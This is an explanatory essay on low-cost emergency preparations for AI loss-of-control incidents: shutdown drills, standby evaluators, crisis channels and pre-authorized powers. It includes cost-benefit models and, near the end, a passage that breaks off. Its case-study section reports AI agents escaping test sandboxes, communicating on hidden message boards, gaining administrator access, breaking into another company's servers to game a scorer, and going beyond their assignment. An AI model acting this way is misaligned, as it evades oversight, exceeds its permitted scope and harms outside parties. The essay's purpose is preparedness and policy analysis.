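# Cheap preparations for rare, extreme AI emergencies

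## The preparations and the emergencies they are for

Emergency preparations for artificial intelligence are arrangements that governments and AI companies make in case an AI system causes very great harm, or is about to. Some are expensive, such as rebuilding a power grid so that a country can survive switching parts of it off. Others cost little and sit idle until an emergency. These include legal powers that a legislature writes in advance, shutdown procedures that staff have practiced on real systems, evaluators and computing on standby, and open lines of communication between the people who would have to act. The preparations are for tail scenarios, which are outcomes that are very unlikely in any one year and very damaging if they happen.

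Three of the four preparations were incomplete or missing in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is an AI model that carries out long tasks on a computer with little human direction.

One of these preparations is a tested shutdown procedure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company now expects the staff who answer its most serious alerts to pause the activity in question unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a rule becomes a tested procedure only after staff have rehearsed it on real systems in a live drill.

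Surge capacity is staff, computing and access that an organization can move to an emergency within hours or days, and evaluators and computing on standby are one form of it. After the break-in, OpenAI allowed three researchers working for METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study dangerous AI behavior, to investigate on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they spent six days there over three visits and received roughly $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. The first visit began on July 29, nine days after OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack. If the terms, access and credits had already been in place, the same people could in principle have started on July 20. Hugging Face lacked an even cheaper preparation, access to a leading lab's model that would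 help with defensive work. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face's responders tried to use such a lab's model, but its guardrails against hacking also hindered defensive work, so they used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead.

A crisis channel is a set of named contacts with a standing agreement about what they will tell each other. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, its responders came back three days later with stolen credentials they had found, and the two companies realized they were probably investigating the same event. A crisis channel could not have helped OpenAI share what it had not yet noticed. But Hugging Face's own investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server, and a known contact gives investigators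 someone to tell about a clue like that.

A pre-authorized power, the one measure with no counterpart in the July story, is legal authority granted before an emergency to take a stated action once a trigger occurs. The trigger is the evidence or finding that permits or requires the action. The rule that halts American stock trading when prices fall rapidly works this way, so nobody has to make the case for a halt during the fall. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes an AI equivalent, a regulator with standing authority to order emergency shutdowns of AI systems across whole sectors.

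### How they differ from prevention

Training models to behave, isolating them during tests and monitoring what they do all lower the chance that an emergency starts. The four preparations have little effect on that chance but limit the harm afterward. Gruetzemacher thinks credible containment plans might also deter an AI system from attempting a takeover, but this is still speculation. Almost all AI safety research has gone into prevention, according to Gruetzemacher, partly because many people assumed that nobody could manage an AI system that had already escaped control. But researchers interviewed for Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone will not prevent more incidents like July's as agents grow more capable. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment its agents broke out of, but the agents escaped by chaining together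 software flaws that nobody knew about.

A measure belongs with these four if it is cheap now, nobody could improvise it in time, and it is useful only when the emergency comes.

A preparation is cheap here if it has a low carrying cost, meaning the yearly cost of keeping it in place, whether or not it is used. Cheap preparations can still be politically difficult to adopt. A statute, for example, costs almost nothing to keep on the books but may be very hard to pass. Gruetzemacher expects little political difficulty with what the paper calls circuit-breakers, automatic halts that operators set up beforehand and can quickly reset, because markets, nuclear plants and electrical grids already have them. Plans to cut off national networks or power supplies would need authorization at the level of national security.

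The test of improvisation rules out anything a competent manager could buy on the day of the emergency. Rented computing is hard to classify. A company can ordinarily get more of it within hours, so a reserve makes sense only if the emergency itself would make computing scarce or unsafe to use. A statute is a clearer example of something that can't be improvised, as is a working relationship between two security teams that have never met.

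Requiring that a measure be useful only in an emergency excludes many worthwhile measures. OpenAI now runs automated monitors over its models' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a task before acting, and has put significantly more computing into them. The monitors catch cheating and broken tests every week, so managers can see that they are useful. An unused emergency power provides no such evidence, and its readiness, the probability that it works when someone needs it, can be zero for years without anybody finding out. Shutdown tools are an intermediate case, because engineers also stop runs for routine reasons.

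### Loss of control, misuse and theft

Most of this planning is for loss of control of a general-purpose AI system. Two definitions are the most influential. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research institute RAND, defines loss of control as situations in which human oversight is not enough to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, "leading to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had advisers from more than 30 countries and international organizations, uses a stricter definition, under which AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible".

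The difference between these definitions matters to anyone deciding what should trigger an emergency plan. RAND's definition depends on a failure of oversight, which a duty officer might recognize in the first hour. The international report's definition depends on how hard recovery will be, which people may learn only by trying. It is more useful for choosing which outcomes deserve a plan, but poor for deciding when to start one. Neither definition supplies a threshold, and Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold in AI companies' published safety frameworks for when an incident should set off an emergency response.

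Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, tried to bring order by sorting outcomes into degrees. They read 130 works, found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 concrete enough to price. They then placed each one by severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and arrived at three degrees:

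- Deviation covers events that do some harm and are easy to stop. A coding agent that wiped a company's production database against instructions is one example.
- Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost. In one scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people pull the systems offline and begin a slow recovery.
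- Strict loss of control covers harm that is maximal and permanent, above all human extinction.

Stix and colleagues separate Deviation from Bounded and Strict loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. They took this threshold from a 2011 US government assessment of national-level threats and adjusted it for inflation. They do not count Deviation as loss of control. Of the 12 priced scenarios, eight were Bounded and four were Strict.

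The scheme is useful for describing emergencies but less useful for measuring them. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so their two-dimensional chart in effect has only one dimension and can't show an incident that does little damage but is very hard to stop. Such an incident might be an early stage of something worse. A count of 12 scenarios records what writers have imagined in detail, which is not the same as what is likely.

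Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues report that some consider it implausible, while others think outcomes as bad as extinction are possible. In February 2026, they judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities but could not yet work on their own for long, because agents lost track of their progress and often failed to adapt to obstacles. Five months later, several hundred agents sustained an attack on another company for days. Bengio and colleagues' judgment that managing the risk could require "substantial advance preparation" despite the uncertainty has held up better than their assessment of what agents could do.

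Two other emergencies call for some of the same measures. One is catastrophic misuse, the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm. Several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The other is theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's monitoring. A developer can cut off a customer who misuses a model it hosts, but its shutdown procedure does not work on a stolen copy. After a theft, it helps to have evaluators who can quickly work out what the thief can do with the model, and a channel for telling governments.

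### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test that measures whether a model can break into software by exploiting its flaws. OpenAI ran it with many of its usual safeguards off to see what the models could do at full strength. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some were impossible.

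Since May, during earlier training, agents had been leaving notes for one another in a shared service that supplied software to the sandboxes. In late May an OpenAI team noticed an agent leaving notes and reaching the internet. On June 27 an alert led responders to the notes again, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 4 the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes, and resumed testing on July 7. By the end of July 8 the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet.

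Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used that board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents used login credentials they found in public and previously unknown software flaws to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and download four private code repositories. They were trying to fool the test's automated scorer. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but had read that the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack lay outside their assignment and carried on, while others declined to take part.

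OpenAI did not learn of the attack on Hugging Face in time to stop it. Activity dropped on July 12 and 13, after many of the agents' runs ended for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. Unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems, where agents were gaining administrator access, alerted the company on July 19. Within about a day, its staff had halted the ExploitGym runs, linked them to Hugging Face, blocked the test and cut the sandboxes' outside connections. Shutting down the family of models behind the attack took longer. OpenAI's teams reported every workload stopped by July 23, then found one more version of the model still running and shut it down on July 29.

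OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", evidence that capable agents can work around technical controls, coordinate through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that no human directed. It put its largest planned training run on hold and began building tools to halt any class of test across the company and developing clearer rules on who may stop or restart a run. It conceded that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had by then refined its monitoring techniques with knowledge of this incident.

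This case was strange but mild, because OpenAI could end the runs itself, without asking a government to cut a network. Gruetzemacher reserves Class 0, the lowest severity class, for incidents of that kind. The paper's example, published two months earlier, is close to what happened. In it, an agent in a datacenter attacks outside systems through unknown software flaws, the developer detects and terminates it, and later tests move somewhere more secure. On Apollo's scale the case looks like a Deviation, at least if one leaves out the cost of OpenAI's training pause, which the company calls significant without giving a figure.

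Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and possibly the last one. The incident can be both mild and a major warning, since "mild" describes the damage done and "warning shot" describes what the agents proved able to do. Similar incidents have also occurred. A day before disclosing this one, OpenAI had described a separate incident in which an unreleased model escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub before OpenAI paused it, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Anthropic and Meta then searched their own records and found that their models had also broken into outside companies, according to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group.

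### The band where preparations matter

OpenAI got through July with improvised arrangements because its slowness did fairly little harm. It took nine days to find the last running copy of a model, but the delay had no irreversible consequences. At the other extreme, some emergencies would be so fast or so severe that no procedure would help. Preparations help in the cases between these extremes, and a simple comparison of times shows which cases those are.

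Suppose, for illustration, that a company with no preparations needs 72 hours to halt a dangerous system and a prepared one needs 2. Both companies succeed if the harm becomes irreversible after a month, and both fail if it becomes irreversible after an hour. If it becomes irreversible after a day, only the prepared company succeeds. In general, preparation determines whether a company averts the catastrophe when *p* < *d* < *u*, where *p* is the prepared response time, *u* is the unprepared response time and *d* is the deadline. In slower cases, preparation may still reduce the damage and save money or trouble, but an unprepared company would also avert the catastrophe.

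The time in this comparison is measured from the start of the danger, so it includes the time taken to recognize the danger. In July, recognition took up most of it. Twenty-two days passed between the June 27 alert and the one that set off a full response, while stopping the test took about a day. A two-hour shutdown procedure would have changed little, because nobody with the authority to use it thought there was an emergency.

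Gruetzemacher's paper helps to locate the upper edge of the band by treating the two halves of the international report's definition as separate problems. Where regaining control is "extremely costly", people need plans for containing the system, removing the threat and recovering. Where it is "impossible", a response plan is useless and only prevention is worthwhile. Somani and colleagues describe this edge in practical terms, warning that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it.

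Whether the band is wide enough to bother with depends on whether a dangerous system would pass through a stage at which people could still stop it. Gruetzemacher thinks it might, and describes a short window in which a highly capable system has begun operating independently but still relies on computers that people can identify and has no backup copies elsewhere. Someone who expects a vastly superhuman system to act only once it is sure of winning will think there is almost no such window. July's events support Gruetzemacher for systems of roughly today's ability, but they are poor evidence about a system that plans to avoid being switched off. The agents left tens of thousands of messages on one company's servers over several days, and nearly everything they did depended on machines that OpenAI could switch off.

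Emergencies inside the band also need different responses. In an accidental loss of control, such as a runaway feedback loop among many AI systems, the danger ends when someone breaks the connection, so an automatic halt is suitable. In an adversarial loss of control, a system works against the response. Gruetzemacher would respond with deliberate, authorized steps of rising severity, and would hold each step until people had verified that the threat was gone. The most severe step is shutting down power and production, which no cheap preparation makes tolerable because it could disrupt food, water and medicine for billions of people.

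Security engineering can extend the range of emergencies in which cheap preparations help. Gruetzemacher mainly hopes it will turn impossible cases into extremely costly ones, for example with robots that stop working unless people keep renewing a cryptographic permission, or with physical shutdown controls at power plants that no software can override. These measures are far from cheap, but in each case they shift, a practiced shutdown or an existing legal power could still prevent some of the losses.

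## Working out what a preparation is worth

A measure that helps only in a narrow band of rare emergencies can still be worth its cost if the losses in that band are large enough. Seven inputs decide whether it is:

yearly net value = *p* × *f* × *r* × *L* − *c* − *q* × *F*

The first product, *p* × *f* × *r* × *L*, is the average yearly loss that the measure prevents. We subtract from this the cost of keeping the measure and the average yearly cost of using it by mistake.

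- *p* is the chance that the emergency happens in a given year. (It is unrelated to the prepared response time, which had the same letter in the comparison of times above.)
- *f* is the share of emergencies in which a working measure makes the difference, which is the share that falls inside the band.
- *r* is readiness, the probability that the measure works on the day.
- *L* is the loss averted, meaning the damage without the measure minus the damage with it.
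- *c* is the carrying cost, including the staff time that drills take up and a yearly share of any setup cost.
- *q* is the chance of a false activation in a given year, where a false activation is the use of an emergency measure when there is no emergency.
- *F* is the cost of one false activation, such as lost revenue, harm to customers who depend on the system, and delayed research.

*L* is easy to overstate, because an emergency measure can do damage of its own even when it succeeds. Stix and colleagues estimated the damage in a scenario where humanity shuts down a runaway network of automated companies and then suffers decades of economic dislocation. They arrived at $16.7 trillion by assuming that the damage would match the fall in world output during the first three years of the Great Depression. The shutdown would therefore avert only the difference between the damage the network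 would otherwise have done and that $16.7 trillion.

The 12 scenarios they priced range from $30 billion to about $550 trillion. The top figure, for extinction, is the average of the world's total wealth ($487 trillion) and an older estimate of $600 trillion that values each life at $50,000. Even this figure is low by the usual standards of public policy. US regulators value a life at about $10 million, 200 times as much as the older estimate does.

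### A shutdown procedure with illustrative numbers

Suppose a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, is considering a tested shutdown procedure. All numbers here are illustrative. The emergency has a 0.1% chance of happening each year (*p*). A working procedure would prevent a $1 trillion loss (*L*) in 5% of such emergencies (*f*), and the procedure has a 50% chance of working (*r*). The average yearly benefit is therefore 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.5 × $1 trillion, or $25 million.

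The procedure costs $5 million a year to maintain (*c*). There is also a 0.5% chance each year (*q*) that someone uses it without cause, which would cost $2 billion (*F*) and so adds an average of $10 million a year. The total cost is $15 million a year, and the net value is $10 million a year.

False activation costs twice as much as the $5 million procedure, although only the $5 million would appear in a budget. Halving *q* would save as much as getting the procedure for free. The obvious way to halve it is to require a second person to confirm the order, but that takes time, and a slower procedure would change the outcome of fewer emergencies.

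An organization may also find such a measure hard to keep. On these numbers, the procedure averts a catastrophe in about one year out of 40,000. False activations happen once in 200 years on average and real emergencies once in 1,000, so at least five out of every six activations would be false. A manager who judged the procedure by its record would probably make the mistake of abolishing it.

Because *p* is the input that people know least about, it helps to solve for it. The break-even probability is the value of *p* at which benefits equal costs:

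break-even *p* = (*c* + *q* × *F*) ÷ (*f* × *r* × *L*)

In the example this is $15 million divided by $25 billion, or 0.06% a year. The US Office of Management and Budget recommends the same approach, which it also calls threshold analysis, when an agency cannot put a price on a rule's important benefits. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) discusses using it to assess restrictions on bomb-making chemicals, where the benefit is preventing attacks. With this approach, people can agree on a decision without agreeing on the risk. Someone who puts *p* at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 5% should both want the procedure in the example, because both estimates are above 0.06%.

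With everything else unchanged, the procedure also stops being worthwhile if *f* falls below 3%, readiness falls below 30%, or a false activation costs more than $4 billion.

Changing one input at a time by a factor of ten gives the following illustrative results, in millions of dollars a year.

| Input | Starting value | Net value if ten times lower | Net value if ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
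| *p*, chance of emergency | 0.1% | −12.5 | +235 |
| *f*, share where it matters | 5% | −12.5 | +235 |
| *r*, readiness | 50% | −12.5 | +35 (at the maximum, 100%) |
| *L*, loss averted | $1 trillion | −12.5 | +235 |
| *c*, carrying cost | $5 million | +14.5 | −35 |
| *q*, chance of false activation | 0.5% | +19 | −80 |
| *F*, cost of false activation | $2 billion | +19 | −80 |

Experts disagree about the chance of losing control of AI by much more than a factor of ten, so the $10 million estimate is unreliable. The table is more useful for showing how the result changes when an assumption is wrong. If there is no danger, the developer loses only $15 million a year. If the danger is ten times greater than the developer assumed, the procedure is worth $235 million. The worst results come from underestimating false activation.

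This favors measures that people can undo quickly. Pausing one company's test runs for a day is cheap even when it is a mistake. Suppose instead that the same trigger shut down a whole sector and a false activation cost $200 billion. If the measure still averted only $1 trillion in losses, the break-even *p* would rise from 0.06% to about 4% a year.

Using a single *p* and a single *L* also lumps different kinds of emergency together. A planner would do better to work out the benefit for each kind separately and add the results, because *f* varies along with *L*. The worst emergencies are probably the fastest and the hardest to stop, so pairing an extinction-sized loss with the *f* of a moderate incident overvalues the measure. Losses may also be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous events account for most of the average, in which case no typical *L* would give the right answer.

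A preparation's net value also depends on whose costs and benefits are counted. If the developer pays all the costs but would bear only a tenth of the $1 trillion loss, the preparation is worth −$12.5 million to the developer, although society as a whole still gains $10 million. A company can therefore calculate correctly and still decline a preparation that would benefit society, which is an argument for a government to require the preparation or pay for it.

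### Jones on the price of survival

The example treats *L* as money, but most of the harm in a true catastrophe would be deaths. Economists have tried to estimate what preventing them is worth. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asked what share of its income a country should give up to make extinction by AI less likely.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, begins with a standard tool of regulation, the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to save one expected life. US agencies use roughly that figure. At that value, an average American would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). That is more than 5% of income a year if spread over 20 years. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly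 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

The model behind the paper has one representative person, who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. At the end of a period of several years, extinction either happens or does not, and earlier spending has lowered its probability. The person should keep spending until another dollar of consumption is worth exactly as much as the extra chance of survival that the dollar could buy. Jones rearranges this condition into a short formula:

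*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

Here *s* is the share of income to spend, *δ* is the risk of extinction, *η* is the percentage by which that risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. Jones suggests cautious values of 0.01 for *η*, 1% for *δ* and 180 for *v*, which give a product of 1.8%.

For the full calculation, Jones assumes a 1% risk over ten years, half of which spending could remove. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half. The model discounts the future at about 1% a year and gives no weight to future generations. It also lowers the value of a life from $10 million to $7.5 million, because the average American would have ten fewer years left by the time the danger arrived. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk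 from 1% to 0.67%. Adding one future generation as large as the present population, with each life worth twice as much because none of it has been lived yet, raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with widely varying inputs. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in about 33%, mainly those where the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. In an interview with Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reported that 1% of US GDP is now more than $310 billion a year, and quoted Jones as saying that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

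The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the simple calculation that introduces it. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years would cost each American about $134,000, but it would lower the risk of death by only a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The mismatch seems to arise because the model weighs one year's spending against a benefit that takes ten years of spending to achieve. When all ten years are counted, the baseline inputs justify no spending, because even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Higher risks or more effective spending would justify spending something, but the averages from the simulations are not safe to rely on.

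The simple calculation holds despite this problem. Removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person at the values regulators ordinarily use, and whether to spend the money depends on how much risk it would remove.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that a planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid existential risk from AI, even if the risk is at the low end of AI experts' estimates. But they compare a risky future with one in which the payment guarantees a good outcome. No available program can guarantee that, so the 10% is the value of a perfect solution and is little help in deciding what to pay for a partial one.

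### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit test

An alternative is to start with programs a government could buy. Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, evaluate a decade of such programs using the cost-benefit test that US agencies apply to road safety and air pollution. Their list includes prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear arms agreements, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect the whole list to cost less than $400 billion.

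They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their probabilities mostly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85% per decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

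The programs, they assume, would lower the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

1. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion of 9 billion people gives each American a 5-in-9 chance of dying. Cutting its probability by 0.1 points therefore saves about 181,500 of 330 million American lives on average.
2. At $7 million each, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
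3. If the government pays everything up front and the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces this to $646 billion.

That is well above the $400 billion cost, even though Shulman and Thornley deliberately chose unfavorable assumptions. With the inputs they consider more reasonable (a cut of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

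The 7% rate matters because it halves the value of a life saved in ten years. In 2023 the Biden administration replaced the old official rates of 3% and 7% with a single rate of 2%. The Trump administration has since reinstated the 2003 guidance, which uses the old rates, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. The programs pass at both of those rates. Discounting hardly affects the shutdown procedure because its costs and expected benefits fall in the same year.

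Future generations play almost no part in the argument. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and those years alone are worth $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley are responding to longtermism, the view that making the long-term future go well deserves particular concern. In one well-known argument, longtermists claim that extinction would be an overwhelming moral loss because so many future people would never exist. Shulman and Thornley object that this would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They would count future people only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them. If each American would pay $5 a year, for instance, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors could rebuild.

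The weak step is the assumption that the programs would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that fit today's evidence and judging that the programs would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. No data support this judgment. The cautious version breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 points, which leaves little room for error.

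Shulman and Thornley's cost estimate is also far below Jones's. They think $400 billion is enough to lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, while Jones's baseline inputs imply about a third of a year's GDP, or roughly $10 trillion. A lower figure is reasonable because their list covers other dangers besides AI and includes some well-understood equipment. But this 25-fold difference in cost affects the conclusion more than anything the two papers assume about discounting or the value of a life.

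The value placed on safety matters less when a measure is cheap. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance. By their method, that spending would pay for itself with about a 1-in-65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe. For the illustrative shutdown procedure, replacing the $1 trillion loss with their lowest valuation of American deaths in a global catastrophe, about $1,270 trillion before discounting, lowers the break-even *p* from 0.06% to roughly one in 2 million a year. The procedure would surely make the difference less often in an emergency that severe, but even if *f* fell a hundredfold, to 0.05%, the break-even *p* would be only about one in 20,000 a year. Someone who gives no weight to future people or to foreigners could still find the procedure worth buying.

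These calculations value each measure separately, but one measure can change the value of another. Shulman and Thornley give an example of two biosecurity programs that would each halve the risk from engineered pathogens. If the risk starts at 1%, the first program removes 0.5 percentage points and the second removes only 0.25. Emergency preparations can also strengthen each other. A shutdown procedure does little if nobody recognizes the emergency, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026. If evaluators on standby doubled *f* for the illustrative procedure, they would add $25 million a year to its value. Planners should therefore value likely combinations of measures as well as each measure alone.

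### Objections to these estimates

Both papers treat extinction, or something near it, as the sum of individual deaths, and value preventing each one at what regulators pay to prevent a traffic death. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, doubts that societies are willing to pay this much, and compares it with US spending on asteroid defense. The United States has spent perhaps $3 billion, on a generous estimate, on finding and deflecting asteroids. Chevalier guesses that this halved the risk, lowering the chance that an asteroid devastates the country within ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of Jones's figure.

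People may spend little on survival even if they value it highly. Chevalier notes that the public may struggle with very small probabilities, and that 60% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought asteroid defense should be NASA's highest priority. Still, the objection weakens the case for expensive proposals. At $0.75 million a life, the benefit in Shulman and Thornley's cautious calculation drops from $646 billion to about $69 billion, far below the cost. The shutdown procedure, with *f* at its original 5%, would still break even at a probability of about one in 230,000 a year.

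Chevalier's other concern is free-riding. When one country pays to reduce a global risk, every country benefits, so each has a reason to let others pay. Worse, if the United States slows its AI development, other countries might speed theirs up. Shulman and Thornley partly avoid the free-riding problem by counting only American lives, which makes their programs worthwhile for the United States even if no other country contributes. They concede that a program costing $1 trillion for the same reduction in risk would need a coalition. A shutdown procedure is cheap enough for one country to fund alone, and because it stays idle until an emergency, it gives rivals little chance to get ahead.

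Critics also question the probabilities. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, warns that the expert surveys Jones cites may suffer from framing effects and overconfidence, and quotes critics who think the survey questions presuppose doom. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that in an earlier survey, machine learning researchers gave implausibly different answers when the wording changed slightly. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes the more basic objection that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people and does not examine its incentives to harm or help them.

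These are reasons to lower *p*, and a break-even calculation shows how far *p* would have to fall before the decision changed. Doubts about a superintelligence's motives also don't address all of the danger, because people can misuse an AI system and a system can cause a disaster by accident. The calculation shows that *p* must exceed 0.06% for the preparation to be worthwhile, but it doesn't show whether *p* is that high.

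Lashkari also questions whether safety spending is separate from AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would change how companies build AI. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this overlap with a lab that divides its computing among customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. Moving computing from customers to safety research early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received during the period of rapid progress. Gan presents these results as a scenario built from judgments about risk. They improve on Jones by including a mechanism through which safety spending reduces risk, but nobody has measured how well that mechanism works. In the model, safety work that also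 speeds up capabilities changes how much has to be given up for a policy. A shutdown procedure has much less of this problem, because practicing how to stop a model teaches a company little about building a stronger one.

A high value of life can also weaken the case for emergency measures. In slides from November 2025, Jones estimates the largest one-time risk of human extinction that people should accept in exchange for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. People who care a great deal about getting richer might accept a 33% risk. With more realistic preferences, under which extra consumption matters less and less, the limit drops to 2% or below. But if AI would also halve death rates, even these more cautious people should accept a risk of about 25%, because dying from AI is about as bad for them as dying from cancer.

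If AI is about to save many lives, halting it by mistake would lead to deaths, and *F* should count them at the same $10 million each. A pause of a few days would barely delay such benefits, but a false activation that led to years of restrictions could cost far more than the $2 billion in the example. *F* would then need as much scrutiny as *L*.

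## Choosing when the probabilities cannot be trusted

Nobody can measure the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe, because none has happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that researchers have few methods for assigning probabilities to the scenarios they write. They also disagree about which events would lead to which. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) calls this deep uncertainty, meaning that the people with a stake in a decision don't know, or can't agree on, the right model or the numbers to put into it.

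Climate economists have argued for years about how useful cost-benefit analysis is under deep uncertainty. One of them proved that the average loss from a catastrophe can have no upper limit, which would make the formula for valuing a preparation useless.

### The dismal theorem

Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $1 trillion loss, a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss, and so on, with each loss ten times larger and ten times rarer than the one before. Each possible loss adds $1 billion to the average yearly loss, so the total depends entirely on where the list stops. If each loss were still ten times larger but a hundred times rarer than the one before, the total would level off at about $1.1 billion, and the largest losses would add very little to it.

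Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that an ordinary lack of data can produce the first kind of list. The argument has three steps:

1. People have to estimate how widely outcomes can vary, for example how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, and they have only a limited amount of data.
2. Because that estimate is itself uncertain, extreme outcomes deserve more probability than they would if the true spread were known. A bell curve of unknown width becomes a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has much fatter tails.
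3. As the scale of the disaster grows, its probability shrinks fairly slowly, as a power of the scale, while the value of each remaining unit of consumption to the people left with so little grows exponentially. The growth eventually wins, however much data people have collected.

The expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is then unlimited, which would justify giving up any amount of consumption today to protect it. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

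Capping the worst possible loss removes the infinity, but then the answer depends on the cap. In one of Weitzman's examples, a society faces a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If it values its survival at 1,000 times its yearly consumption, it should give up about 83% of consumption to avoid the risk. At 100 times, roughly the multiple regulators use to value one person's life, the figure falls to 33%. A planner cannot determine from evidence which multiple is right.

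Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen dangers that might be as bad as climate change, but was less worried about them. He ranked such dangers by how much people know that limits the probability of extreme outcomes. Astronomers can put a low upper limit on the chance of a large asteroid impact because they know asteroids' orbits and have a record of past collisions. Loss of control of AI has no such record, and no known law of nature rules out the worst cases. By Weitzman's test, it now looks like one of the dangers to which the theorem might apply.

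### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus of Yale, a pioneer of climate economics, first replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* and extended his reply in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). He accepted the mathematics but thought the assumptions were very strong. They include that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, and that either the tail is extremely fat or people are extremely averse to risk.

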